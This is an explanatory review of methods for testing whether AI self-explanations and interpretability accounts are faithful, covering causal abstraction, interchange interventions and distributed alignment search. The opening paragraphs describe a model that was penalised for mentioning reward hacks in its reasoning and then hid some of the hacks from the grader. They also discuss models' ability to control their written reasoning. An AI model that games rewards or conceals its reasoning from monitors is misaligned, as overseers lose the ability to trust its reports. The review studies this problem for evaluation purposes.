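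In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

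The reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. An admission is therefore useful evidence of a hack even after such training, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that no hack occurred. An evaluator who relies on written reasoning needs to know whether the developer's training put pressure on it. Models also vary in how well they can control their written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

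### Are these fair tests of self-explanations?

Mayne and colleagues argue that self-explanations, though imperfect, contain too much useful information to discard. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them "questionably faithful" and argue that the usual tests aren't suited to them.

Their most basic objection is that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. It writes the explanation the way it writes any other text, with no record of its computation to consult. The best available reply is the comparison with other models' explanations, since a model with no special access to itself shouldn't have a consistent advantage over them. But the advantage is only a few percentage points, so the objection may be right about most of what an explanation contains.

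They also object that an explanation may fail a test by chance, because models' answers vary from run to run. To estimate this effect, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's own explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

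Another objection concerns tests that delete or replace words in the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still classify a review as positive or negative after the test removes every word that expresses an opinion, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Unnatural text can also make a model refuse to answer. Using pairs of real records, as Mayne and colleagues mostly do, avoids much of this problem. Such pairs are harder to find for an agent's work, because two situations rarely differ in only one or two ways.

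Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. The poker agent played differently when its instructions told it to apply the rule without caveats. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with the same instructions and output format it will have in use. Otherwise the evaluator may find the reasons for decisions the agent would not normally make.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using self-explanations mainly as arguments for a person to assess. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is sensible when a person makes the decision, because a good argument is useful whatever process produced it. The approach helps less when an agent has already acted. An agent might give a manager an excellent case for supplier B that had nothing to do with why it ordered from them, and the manager would then learn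 little about what the agent will order next month. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that explanations aren't enough on their own when agents make high-stakes decisions without supervision.

The positive results also come from questions where the models had no clear reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how this setting relates to one in which a model tries to conceal its reasoning. A good average score on questions about patients and household incomes therefore can't show that an agent would disclose a reason its developer had penalised.

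## Testing an account of a network's internal computation by intervention

Tests that only change a model's input can't distinguish between two processes that produce the same output for every input. To tell them apart, researchers have to change part of the computation while it is running. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment far better than brains or economies do, because researchers can read and set every activation exactly.

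These experiments test for *causal abstraction*. An account meets this condition if interventions on the network have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the account. The idea also helps answer Putnam and Searle's argument that almost any object can count as running almost any program. The philosopher David Chalmers held that a physical system runs a program only if the causal relations among its parts match the program's structure. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define what counts as a match.

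### Translating states and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a *mechanism*, which is a rule that sets the variable's value from the values of the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and whose mechanisms come from its weights. The account "add x and y, then add z" is also a causal model, with an intermediate variable $p$, an output $o$, and the mechanisms $p=x+y$ and $o=p+z$. We intervene on a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Giving the model an input is an intervention on its input variables.

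Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the account. We need two maps between them. The *state map* $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the account. The *intervention map* $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the account. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call the account an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

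$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Solve}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the state of the network after the intervention. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the account.

The map $\omega$ doesn't have to cover every intervention a tester could make. If four activations together represent $p$, setting only one of them may not correspond to anything in the account, and then the equation doesn't apply.

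*Constructive abstraction* adds to the equation a requirement that the account's variables correspond to particular places in the network. An *alignment* specifies this correspondence by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a function that computes the high-level variable's value from that group. The groups can't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. The alignment determines both $\tau$ and $\omega$. Every constructive abstraction can be broken down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that the account treats as the same.

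### Which two numbers does the network add first?

Suppose that, according to the account, a network adds $x$ and $y$ first and then adds $z$. Checking even thousands of its answers would not show whether this is true, because a network that adds $y$ and $z$ first would also get them right.

An *interchange intervention* distinguishes between the two. It runs the network on a *base* input while setting one internal part to the value that part takes on a *source* input. For example, if the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the account gives $p=4+5=9$ for the source. Using this value in the base run gives $9+3=12$, so the account predicts an output of 12.

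Now do the same to each network at its own intermediate node:

| | Output for (1, 2, 3) | Output for (4, 5, 7) | Node's value on the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account: $x+y$ first | 6 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Network that adds $x$ and $y$ first | 6 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Network that adds $y$ and $z$ first | 6 | 16 | 12 | 13 |

The last network outputs 13 because it adds the source's $5+7$ to the base's 1. Its ordinary answers are all correct, so we can detect the error in the account only by making the swap.

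An evaluator needs to test many pairs of inputs, because some pairs don't distinguish the two networks. With the source (4, 5, 6), for example, both would output 12 after the swap. The result can also depend on where the evaluator intervenes. This small network has only one intermediate node, but in a large network the account might fail at one place and hold at another, so a single failure is evidence against only one alignment of the account with the network.

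Taking the new value from a real input also keeps its meaning clear. If a tester set a group of activations to arbitrary numbers, the network could enter a state that no input produces, and nobody could say what the account predicts in that state.

Real networks may fit no simple account exactly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each between 1 and 10. They tested different accounts of what the network had added by each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, so the network had apparently added nothing yet. By layer 11, they could locate only the full sum. In between, every account that specified a partial sum was only partly accurate. The account in which the network adds $x$ and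 $y$ first did better than those with the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so $z$ can't affect how it processes $y$.

The account "the network holds the whole sum" passed perfectly at every layer, but this is uninformative because swapping in everything that determines the output at an early layer produces the source input's answer whether or not the network has added the numbers yet.

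Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. They combine several accounts and assign each input to one of them, or to an account with no internal structure. The evaluator can then choose between explaining more inputs and explaining them more accurately. An account with no internal structure can't be wrong about the inside of the network, so anyone reporting high accuracy should also say how many inputs the detailed accounts cover.

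### Correct readings, wrong mechanism

An account can describe a network's internal state correctly on every input and still be wrong about how the network uses that state. One of the examples in *Causal Abstraction* shows this, although Geiger and colleagues use it for another purpose. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

$$y_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=x_1+x_2,$$

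and then outputting $\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3)$. The account is that the network first decides which number is larger and then outputs that number. We can read the decision from $y_1$ and $y_2$, since $y_1$ is positive when the first number is larger and $y_2$ is positive when the second is. This reading is always right, and so is the output.

Geiger and colleagues present the account as a constructive abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention with base (5, 3) and source (1, 5). On the source, the second number is larger, with $y_1=0$ and $y_2=4$. If we put this decision into the account's base run, the account outputs the second number, 3. If we put the source's $y_1$ and $y_2$ into the network's base run, the network outputs $\tfrac12(0+4+8)=6$, which is neither of the base inputs.

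The network adds the sum of the two numbers to the size of their difference and halves the result, without selecting either number. An account that uses the size of the difference as its intermediate variable predicts 6 and passes.

### Counting the swaps that match

Few accounts of trained networks are exactly right, so researchers usually report *interchange-intervention accuracy*. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the account's prediction. For a set $D$ of base and source pairs $(b,s)$,

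$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr].$$

Here $V$ is the variable being tested, $V\leftarrow s$ means setting it to its value on the source, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the score is ordinary accuracy.

If a system is small enough, software can test every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues did this with the hand-built network that compares two pairs. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. Swapping both variables from different sources adds another 531,441 combinations. The network matched the account on all of them, which proves the account for this network and this set of interventions.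 For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the combinations.

A score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. If the output is yes or no, a wrong account can match it about half the time by luck, so a score of 60% is only about 10 points above chance.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score compares only outputs and ignores the account's variables and mechanisms. An account that stores $x+y$ would get the same score as one that stores twice $x+y$ and halves it later. That difference is harmless, but the equal scores show that a high score supports an account only as far as the tested swaps can distinguish it from rival accounts.

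### When a variable is spread over many neurons

The early tests assumed that each variable in an account corresponds to its own group of neurons. Often it doesn't, because one neuron can contribute to several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

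$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8. The account says that the network keeps the two inputs separate and then checks that both are 1.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the account implies that swapping in the source's first input should change the answer to "true". If we assume that $h_1$ holds the first input and swap it, the total is about 1.54 and the answer stays "false". But the two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair $(h_1,h_2)$ back, its coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a total of about 1.88, and the answer becomes "true", as predicted.

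*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an account, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates in the base run with those from the source run.
3. Rotate the activations back and let the network finish.
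4. Compare the output with the account's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The weights of the network never change. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are the chosen directions, the swap replaces the base activations $h_b$ with

$$h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations. This changes only the part of the activations that lies along the chosen directions. The learned rotation, together with the coordinates assigned to each variable, is the *alignment map*.

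### Pairs that match, and words that only seem to

The 2023 paper's main experiment is the one mentioned earlier, in which researchers found "pair one matches" only by using a rotation, in networks that had learned the pair-matching task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the trained networks answered perfectly even for objects they had never seen. The researchers compared three accounts, each describing a method that solves the task perfectly. The table gives the best accuracy in the networks' first layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

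| What the network is supposed to work out first | Learned rotation | Closest alignment with single neurons | Best group of neighbouring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The first two accounts don't conflict, since the second covers only half of what the first covers. The third account's failure shows that the search can't make every correct algorithm fit. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data that the researchers used to fit the rotation, so they somewhat favour the method.

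Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the part that stands for "the left pair matches" was a record of the objects themselves. They searched it for the identity of the first object and scored about 0.51. So that part of the network stored the relation between the two objects but not the objects themselves.

A second experiment turned out differently. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "talking to someone in a taxi" implies "talking to someone in a car". According to the account they tested, BERT works out whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentences contain a negation. The account scored a perfect 1.00. But when the researchers searched inside the part of the network that stood for the relation between the words, they found that it represented the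 individual words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Swapping the words also swapped the relation between them. An evaluator who stopped at the perfect score would have concluded that BERT works out the relation earlier than it does.

The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. The search couldn't raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in networks with very large hidden layers, because there was so much random structure to choose from. Researchers have since proved that essentially any network can be made to fit any algorithm if there is no restriction on the map.

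### From price tags to months

The first application to a large language model is now mainly of historical interest. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four accounts with a version of the search that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs:

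| Account | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then use the result to decide | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits separately, then combine the results | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint of the range | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Treat the two limits as a single unit | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four accounts give the right answer for every price, so the model's answers alone couldn't have distinguished between them. The comparison is more convincing than any single score because the search could adjust a 4,096-by-4,096 rotation, with 16.8 million numbers, and still couldn't make the last two accounts fit as well as the first two.

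In a more recent experiment that resembles the three-number example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that the model moves six places around this circle from August to February. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February.

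Both accounts predict the same answer to every question, but they differ on whether the model represents a position on the circle or the number 14 just before it answers. Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the calculation takes place. Just before one block of neurons in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy. For example, swapping October from another question into "two months after April" made the model answer December. Immediately after that block, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and they could swap the answer instead, so the block had evidently combined the two inputs.

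They then swapped activations between different tasks. If the model computes 14 on its way to February, moving that part of the computation into an ordinary sum should make it output 14. This worked in over 60% of the tests, counting cases where the model output 114 instead, and it never output a month. Questions with the same month as the answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. This is strong evidence against the circle account, in which 3 and 15 are the same point. In the other direction, swapping in the result of "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February".

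The swaps also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. When Llama wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", swapping the result into a sum revealed the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

The circle is real, but the model doesn't do the addition there. Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find it at the end of the question until layers 22–25, well after layer 18. An account based only on what the activations look like would have been plausible but wrong.

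### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Several other well-known tests are variations on the same experiment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups them with causal abstraction because they all involve intervening on a network to learn about it.

In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. Geiger and colleagues propose treating the term as a synonym for interchange intervention. People often patch without a detailed account, to find out how much a part affects the output. This amounts to testing a simple account with three variables: the input, the part and the output. In the network that adds $x$ and $y$ first, replacing the whole base input with the source input changes the output from 6 to 16. Patching only the intermediate node changes it from 6 to 12. So 6 of the 10 points of change come through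 the node, and the other 4 come through $z$.

*Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers set the activity of one part of the network to zero, to its average value or to random noise, and see what the network can no longer do. This can show that the part is necessary for a task, but it gives little idea of what the part represents.

*Causal scrubbing* tests an account by swapping activations in ways that should leave the network working if the account is right. For each part that matters according to the account, the tester replaces its activations with those from another input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. The tester replaces all other activations with ones from random inputs.

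For example, if the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 1, 9), then $x+y=3$ in both. If the account "add $x$ and $y$ first" is right, swapping in the source's value for the intermediate node should leave the answer at 6. In the network that adds $y$ and $z$ first, the node's value on the source is 10, so the swap changes the answer to $1+10=11$.

Causal scrubbing intervenes on the whole network at once, so it can detect when an account omits something the behaviour depends on. But it uses the account only to choose which inputs count as equivalent, and doesn't test what the account predicts will happen when one of its variables changes. An interchange test checks those predictions, so the two tests work well together.

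### Changes by a tester and actions by an agent

Causal abstraction resembles the m-bisimulation of Banihashemi and colleagues, since both require two descriptions to stay matched after a change. In m-bisimulation the changes are actions the agent can take, whereas in causal abstraction a tester makes changes inside the agent, including many that would never happen in normal use.

An account can therefore be bisimilar to a network and still fail an intervention test. The network that finds the larger of two numbers is an example, if "process this pair" is the only kind of action. After every action, the account has the correct value for the condition "the first number is larger" and the correct output, so it is bisimilar to the network. But it fails when a tester swaps the network's internal activations.

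A high-level theory can also pass intervention tests but fail bisimulation. Suppose a purchasing agent's network compares two prices and orders from the cheaper supplier, and swapping in prices from other situations always changes the order as the theory predicts. But supplier B has closed the customer's account, so the agent's orders to B never go through. A theory in which "order from B" is possible whenever B is cheaper would fail bisimulation, even though it correctly describes the network's choice.

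A claim about what produced an agent's choice, such as "it chose B because B was cheaper", needs a test by intervention. A claim about what the agent can do, such as "it can't delete customer records", instead needs a condition like soundness.

Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025) combine the two kinds of condition in *Causality and Decision-making*. They describe systems whose components change according to rules, and define an intervention as replacing some of those rules. In one example, a component cycles through three behaviours, and a second component switches on only when the first shows a particular behaviour. If someone forces the first component to stay in a different behaviour, the second can never switch on. They extend bisimulation to cover such interventions, so that matching systems must behave alike both in their ordinary steps and after someone changes the rules. They apply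 the framework to failures in networks of software services, not to language models.

### One equation for several frameworks

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that most definitions of causal abstraction are versions of one equation. They start from the *queries* that a model can answer, such as "what is the output if the input is $x$ and someone sets $p$ to 9?" Let $Q_H$ be a query to the account and $Q_L$ the matching query to the low-level system. Then the equation is

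$$\tau_{\text{out}}\circ Q_L \;=\; Q_H\circ\tau_{\text{in}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$ translate the inputs and outputs, and the circle means that the operation on the right comes first. We can put the query to the low-level system and translate the answer, or translate the input and put the query to the account, and the result must be the same. In category theory, the branch of mathematics that Lorenz and Tull use, this makes an abstraction a *natural transformation*, a consistent way of translating one whole system of processes into another.

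Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions for matching the queries. A *downward* abstraction finds a low-level query for each query to the account. An *upward* abstraction starts from specific low-level interventions and finds what they correspond to in the account, as $\omega$ does. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is often more fundamental.

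Geiger and colleagues don't discuss the situation calculus, but its mappings follow a similar pattern to theirs. The refinement mapping translates "deliver" down into unloading and getting a signature, and decoding a log translates those two steps back up into "deliver". An action and its program must also lead to matching states. The two theories differ because a bisimulation has to pair more than one possible outcome when an action can end in several ways. *Abstract interpretation*, a standard method for analysing programs, is closer to their theory. They say it is a special case of constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level one.

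Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter condition, under which every mechanism in the account must separately match a piece of the low-level system. The usual definition of constructive abstraction doesn't require this, because it compares the models' overall results under interventions. The stricter condition would be useful to an evaluator who wants to rely on one step of an account on its own, for instance to repair only the step where Llama turns 14 into February. It is not yet clear how many of the abstractions that researchers have found in real networks would meet it.

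## What a passed intervention test does and does not establish

An account can match a network on every interchange intervention and still describe the wrong computation. It can also score well on average but fail on the inputs a reader cares about. In a small test, it can score well by luck, which is the only one of these three problems that running more tests helps with.

### When the map does the work

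Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any map that re-describes a layer's activations without losing information. The tester could use such a map and swap coordinates in the new description.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network and any account of how it does its task, some map makes every interchange intervention match the account, provided that:

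1. the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all texts can;
2. every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
3. at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
4. the network has room to give each variable in the account its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer;
5. the network does the task correctly.

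The proof builds the map as a huge lookup table. For the network that adds $y$ and $z$ first, the false account is that it adds $x$ and $y$ first. If one layer holds $x$, $y+z$ and a faint trace of $y$, no two inputs produce the same activations there. We can then give each activation state new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate on its own identifies the input, and label one of them "$x+y$". This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.

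We swap the "$x+y$" coordinate from the source (4, 5, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3). No real input produces the resulting mixture, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The account predicts an output of 12, so we choose activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. We do the same for every other mixture, and we never run out of suitable activations because infinitely many lead to each output. The swaps then always agree with the account because we built its predictions into the map.

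This would fail without the trace of $y$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) would produce the same activations in that layer, since both give $x=1$ and $y+z=5$. Under the account, $x+y$ must be 3 for the first and 4 for the second, and no map can give two different values for the same activations. A layer that has lost information can therefore refute an account even if we allow every map. This is unlikely to happen in language models, because Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer (the usual design for a language model) with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

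### Matching accounts to untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their non-linear maps were small neural networks that can be run backwards.

On the pair-matching task, linear maps gave much the same pattern as in the earlier experiments. The accounts about matching pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With non-linear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer seemed to show where the network keeps its comparisons. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

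The account in which the network first copies one of the objects stayed near 50% accuracy, even with non-linear maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for it too. Sutter and colleagues could fit that account to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not to 1.28 million, probably because their maps were too small to hold such a large table.

They also tested language models on *indirect object identification*. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply the name "Juana". According to the account, the model finds the name that is repeated as the giver and chooses the other. The maps matched this account to Pythia models, a family of small open language models, with 100% accuracy when the models had random weights. A random network scrambles the names without losing them, so a powerful map can do the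 task itself and put the answer where the network will output it.

The largest Pythia model in the study began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the account almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training does build something like the account into the network, in a form that simpler maps can capture as training continues.

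### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can do much less of the task themselves and fall outside the theorem. But this limit could make a correct account fail, because researchers have found evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues call this choice between a limit that is too strict and a test that is uninformative the non-linear representation dilemma.

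Another check is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table doesn't work for inputs it doesn't contain. However, new sentences are not enough if they reuse names from training, as they did in the main experiment on names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

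An evaluator can also report scores for maps of increasing complexity, from single neurons through linear maps to larger non-linear ones, and run the same tests on a network with random weights. A score of 95% means little if the random network reaches 93% with the same kind of map. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. Researchers disagreed about the same question for *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations, and never settled it. Reporting the whole range at least lets readers apply their own limit.

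### A linear map can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intervention test can mislead even when it uses a linear map. Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes its verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connect it to nothing later in the network, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still tie this neuron to the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping the "gender" of a woman into a sentence about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

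Ordinary sentences would expose that account, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". A parasite is harder to notice when the account also gives the right answers. For example, suppose the network that adds $y$ and $z$ first has a layer with $a=x$ and $b=y+z$, and outputs $a+b$. We add an idle neuron $c=x+y$ that nothing later uses. Then we describe the layer by the coordinates $c$, $a-c$ and $b$, which is a linear map that loses nothing, and test the false account by swapping only the coordinate $c$:

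| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a-c$ | Output $a+b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | 4 | 12 | 9 | −5 | 16 |
| Base after the swap | 7 | 5 | 9 | −2 | 12 |

The false account predicts $9+3=12$, so it passes. It also passes for every other pair, because keeping $a-c$ fixed means $a$ has to change by the same amount as $c$. Testing on new inputs can't help, since the map works on all of them. Allowing only rotations doesn't help either, because a rotation can do almost the same thing if the idle neuron's values are large. But if we change $c$ and leave $a$ and $b$ alone, the output stays the same, which shows that the network doesn't use $c$.

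Sutter, Yao and their colleagues report that distributed alignment search also found such features in practice, in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They acknowledge that Wu and colleagues had answered a similar worry by arguing that an intervention isn't wrong just because it uses directions that don't normally affect the output. That is a fair reply if someone only wants to control the output, but it doesn't support an account of how the network normally produces it.

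### Several accounts for one network

The correct account of this network, that it adds $y$ and $z$ first, also scores 100%, because swapping $b$ gives the base's $x$ plus the source's $y+z$, as that account predicts. Two incompatible accounts can therefore both score 100% on the same network.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found throughout their experiments that more than one explanation fitted the same network. Several algorithms fitted it, and a single algorithm fitted different parts of its activations. When they instead began by looking for a *circuit*, a subset of the network that reproduces its behaviour, they found several, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network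 a variable is represented.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, as with the two compatible accounts of the pair-matching networks. Accounts that contradict each other are a problem if they disagree about something the reader wants to know. For instance, a developer who believes the false account of the adding network would expect deleting $c$ to ruin the network's answers, but deleting it would change nothing.

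Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that which mappings to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction. This works if the evaluator specifies the predictions. "Swapping this part changes the answer as follows" and "deleting this neuron ruins the answer" are different predictions, and the two accounts of the adding network differ only on the second. So when an explanation scores high, the evaluator should write down the most plausible rival, look for an intervention on which the two disagree, and try it.

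### Finding the inputs on which an account holds

A score of 78% could mean that an account is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the account.
2. Find the best alignment for the account.
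3. Take pairs of inputs and swap in both directions. Link two inputs if both results match the account, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. This group is a *bucket*.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and try it on new inputs.

The last step is necessary because the search picks inputs on which the account did well, which partly guarantees a high score within the bucket. If the classifier can also pick out new inputs on which the account works, the bucket reflects a real difference between inputs.

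Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate a formula of the form "(A and B) or C". Their account, that a certain part of the network held the final answer, scored about 78%. The main bucket contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. For those inputs the answer is the same as C, which suggests that this part of the network held C rather than the final answer.

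A short calculation supports this. Suppose the part holds exactly C, A, B and C are each true half the time, and we draw pairs at random. A swap then gives the wrong result only if C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. This happens in $\tfrac12\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{3}{16}$ of cases, so the false account should score about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. Nobody could have told from the 78% alone that the account had named the wrong variable.

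They then added "A and B" to the account as a separate variable, found where the network represented it, and repeated the procedure. This recovered the whole structure of the formula. It also ruled out the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

In their next example, the account is right for only some inputs. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled the cup. According to the account, the model finds the position of the right statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of pairs were linked, and the bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. When Li and colleagues used those four positions to select new inputs, the account scored 90%, and when a classifier selected the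 inputs from features of the model's activations, it scored 98%. A faithful version of the account would therefore cover only statements near the beginning or end of the list.

A bucket can also make a failed account look partly successful. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The alignment scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within buckets of English-speaking cities and of Spanish-speaking cities. If both cities are English-speaking, the account predicts that swapping the language changes nothing, so a part of the network unrelated to language would also pass. A bucket is therefore good evidence for an account only if the variable takes different values within it, and Li and colleagues rightly treat this alignment as a failure.

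### Combining accounts

If different accounts work for different inputs, we can join them into one, as Pîslar and colleagues do. For example, the combined account of a network that adds three numbers might be that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first if $x$ is at most 3, adds $y$ and $z$ first if $x$ is between 4 and 6, and otherwise adds all three at once.

The assignment procedure first computes the result of swapping every pair of inputs under each account. It then repeatedly picks the account that can cover the most unassigned inputs without falling below a set minimum accuracy. The share of inputs covered by accounts with some internal structure measures how much the combination explains.

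On a task with 64 short logical formulas, no single account of one layer of GPT-2 small covered more than half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of accounts covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the researchers lowered the minimum accuracy to 80%, every account covered all the inputs, so combining them added no coverage.

Combining accounts makes the description less simple, because each additional account makes it longer. If we allowed a separate account for every input, we would be back to a lookup table. The method also returns a list of inputs for each account, not a rule such as "when $x$ is at most 3". A list is manageable with 64 inputs, but for a language model somebody would have to find a rule and test it on new inputs, as Li and colleagues do with their classifiers.

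### How many tests are enough

Even for a fixed account and a fixed map, a score from a few hundred swaps is only an estimate, like an opinion poll. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, published in July 2026, is a method for calculating how far off the estimate could be.

The evaluator first has to declare which inputs and interventions the tests will use and how often each will come up. These choices can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each kept neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped in a test, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed 68.9% of the time. Both figures are correct, so "99% faithful" is incomplete without the swap rate.

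Suppose the evaluator decides on $n$ tests in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate differs from the true score by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

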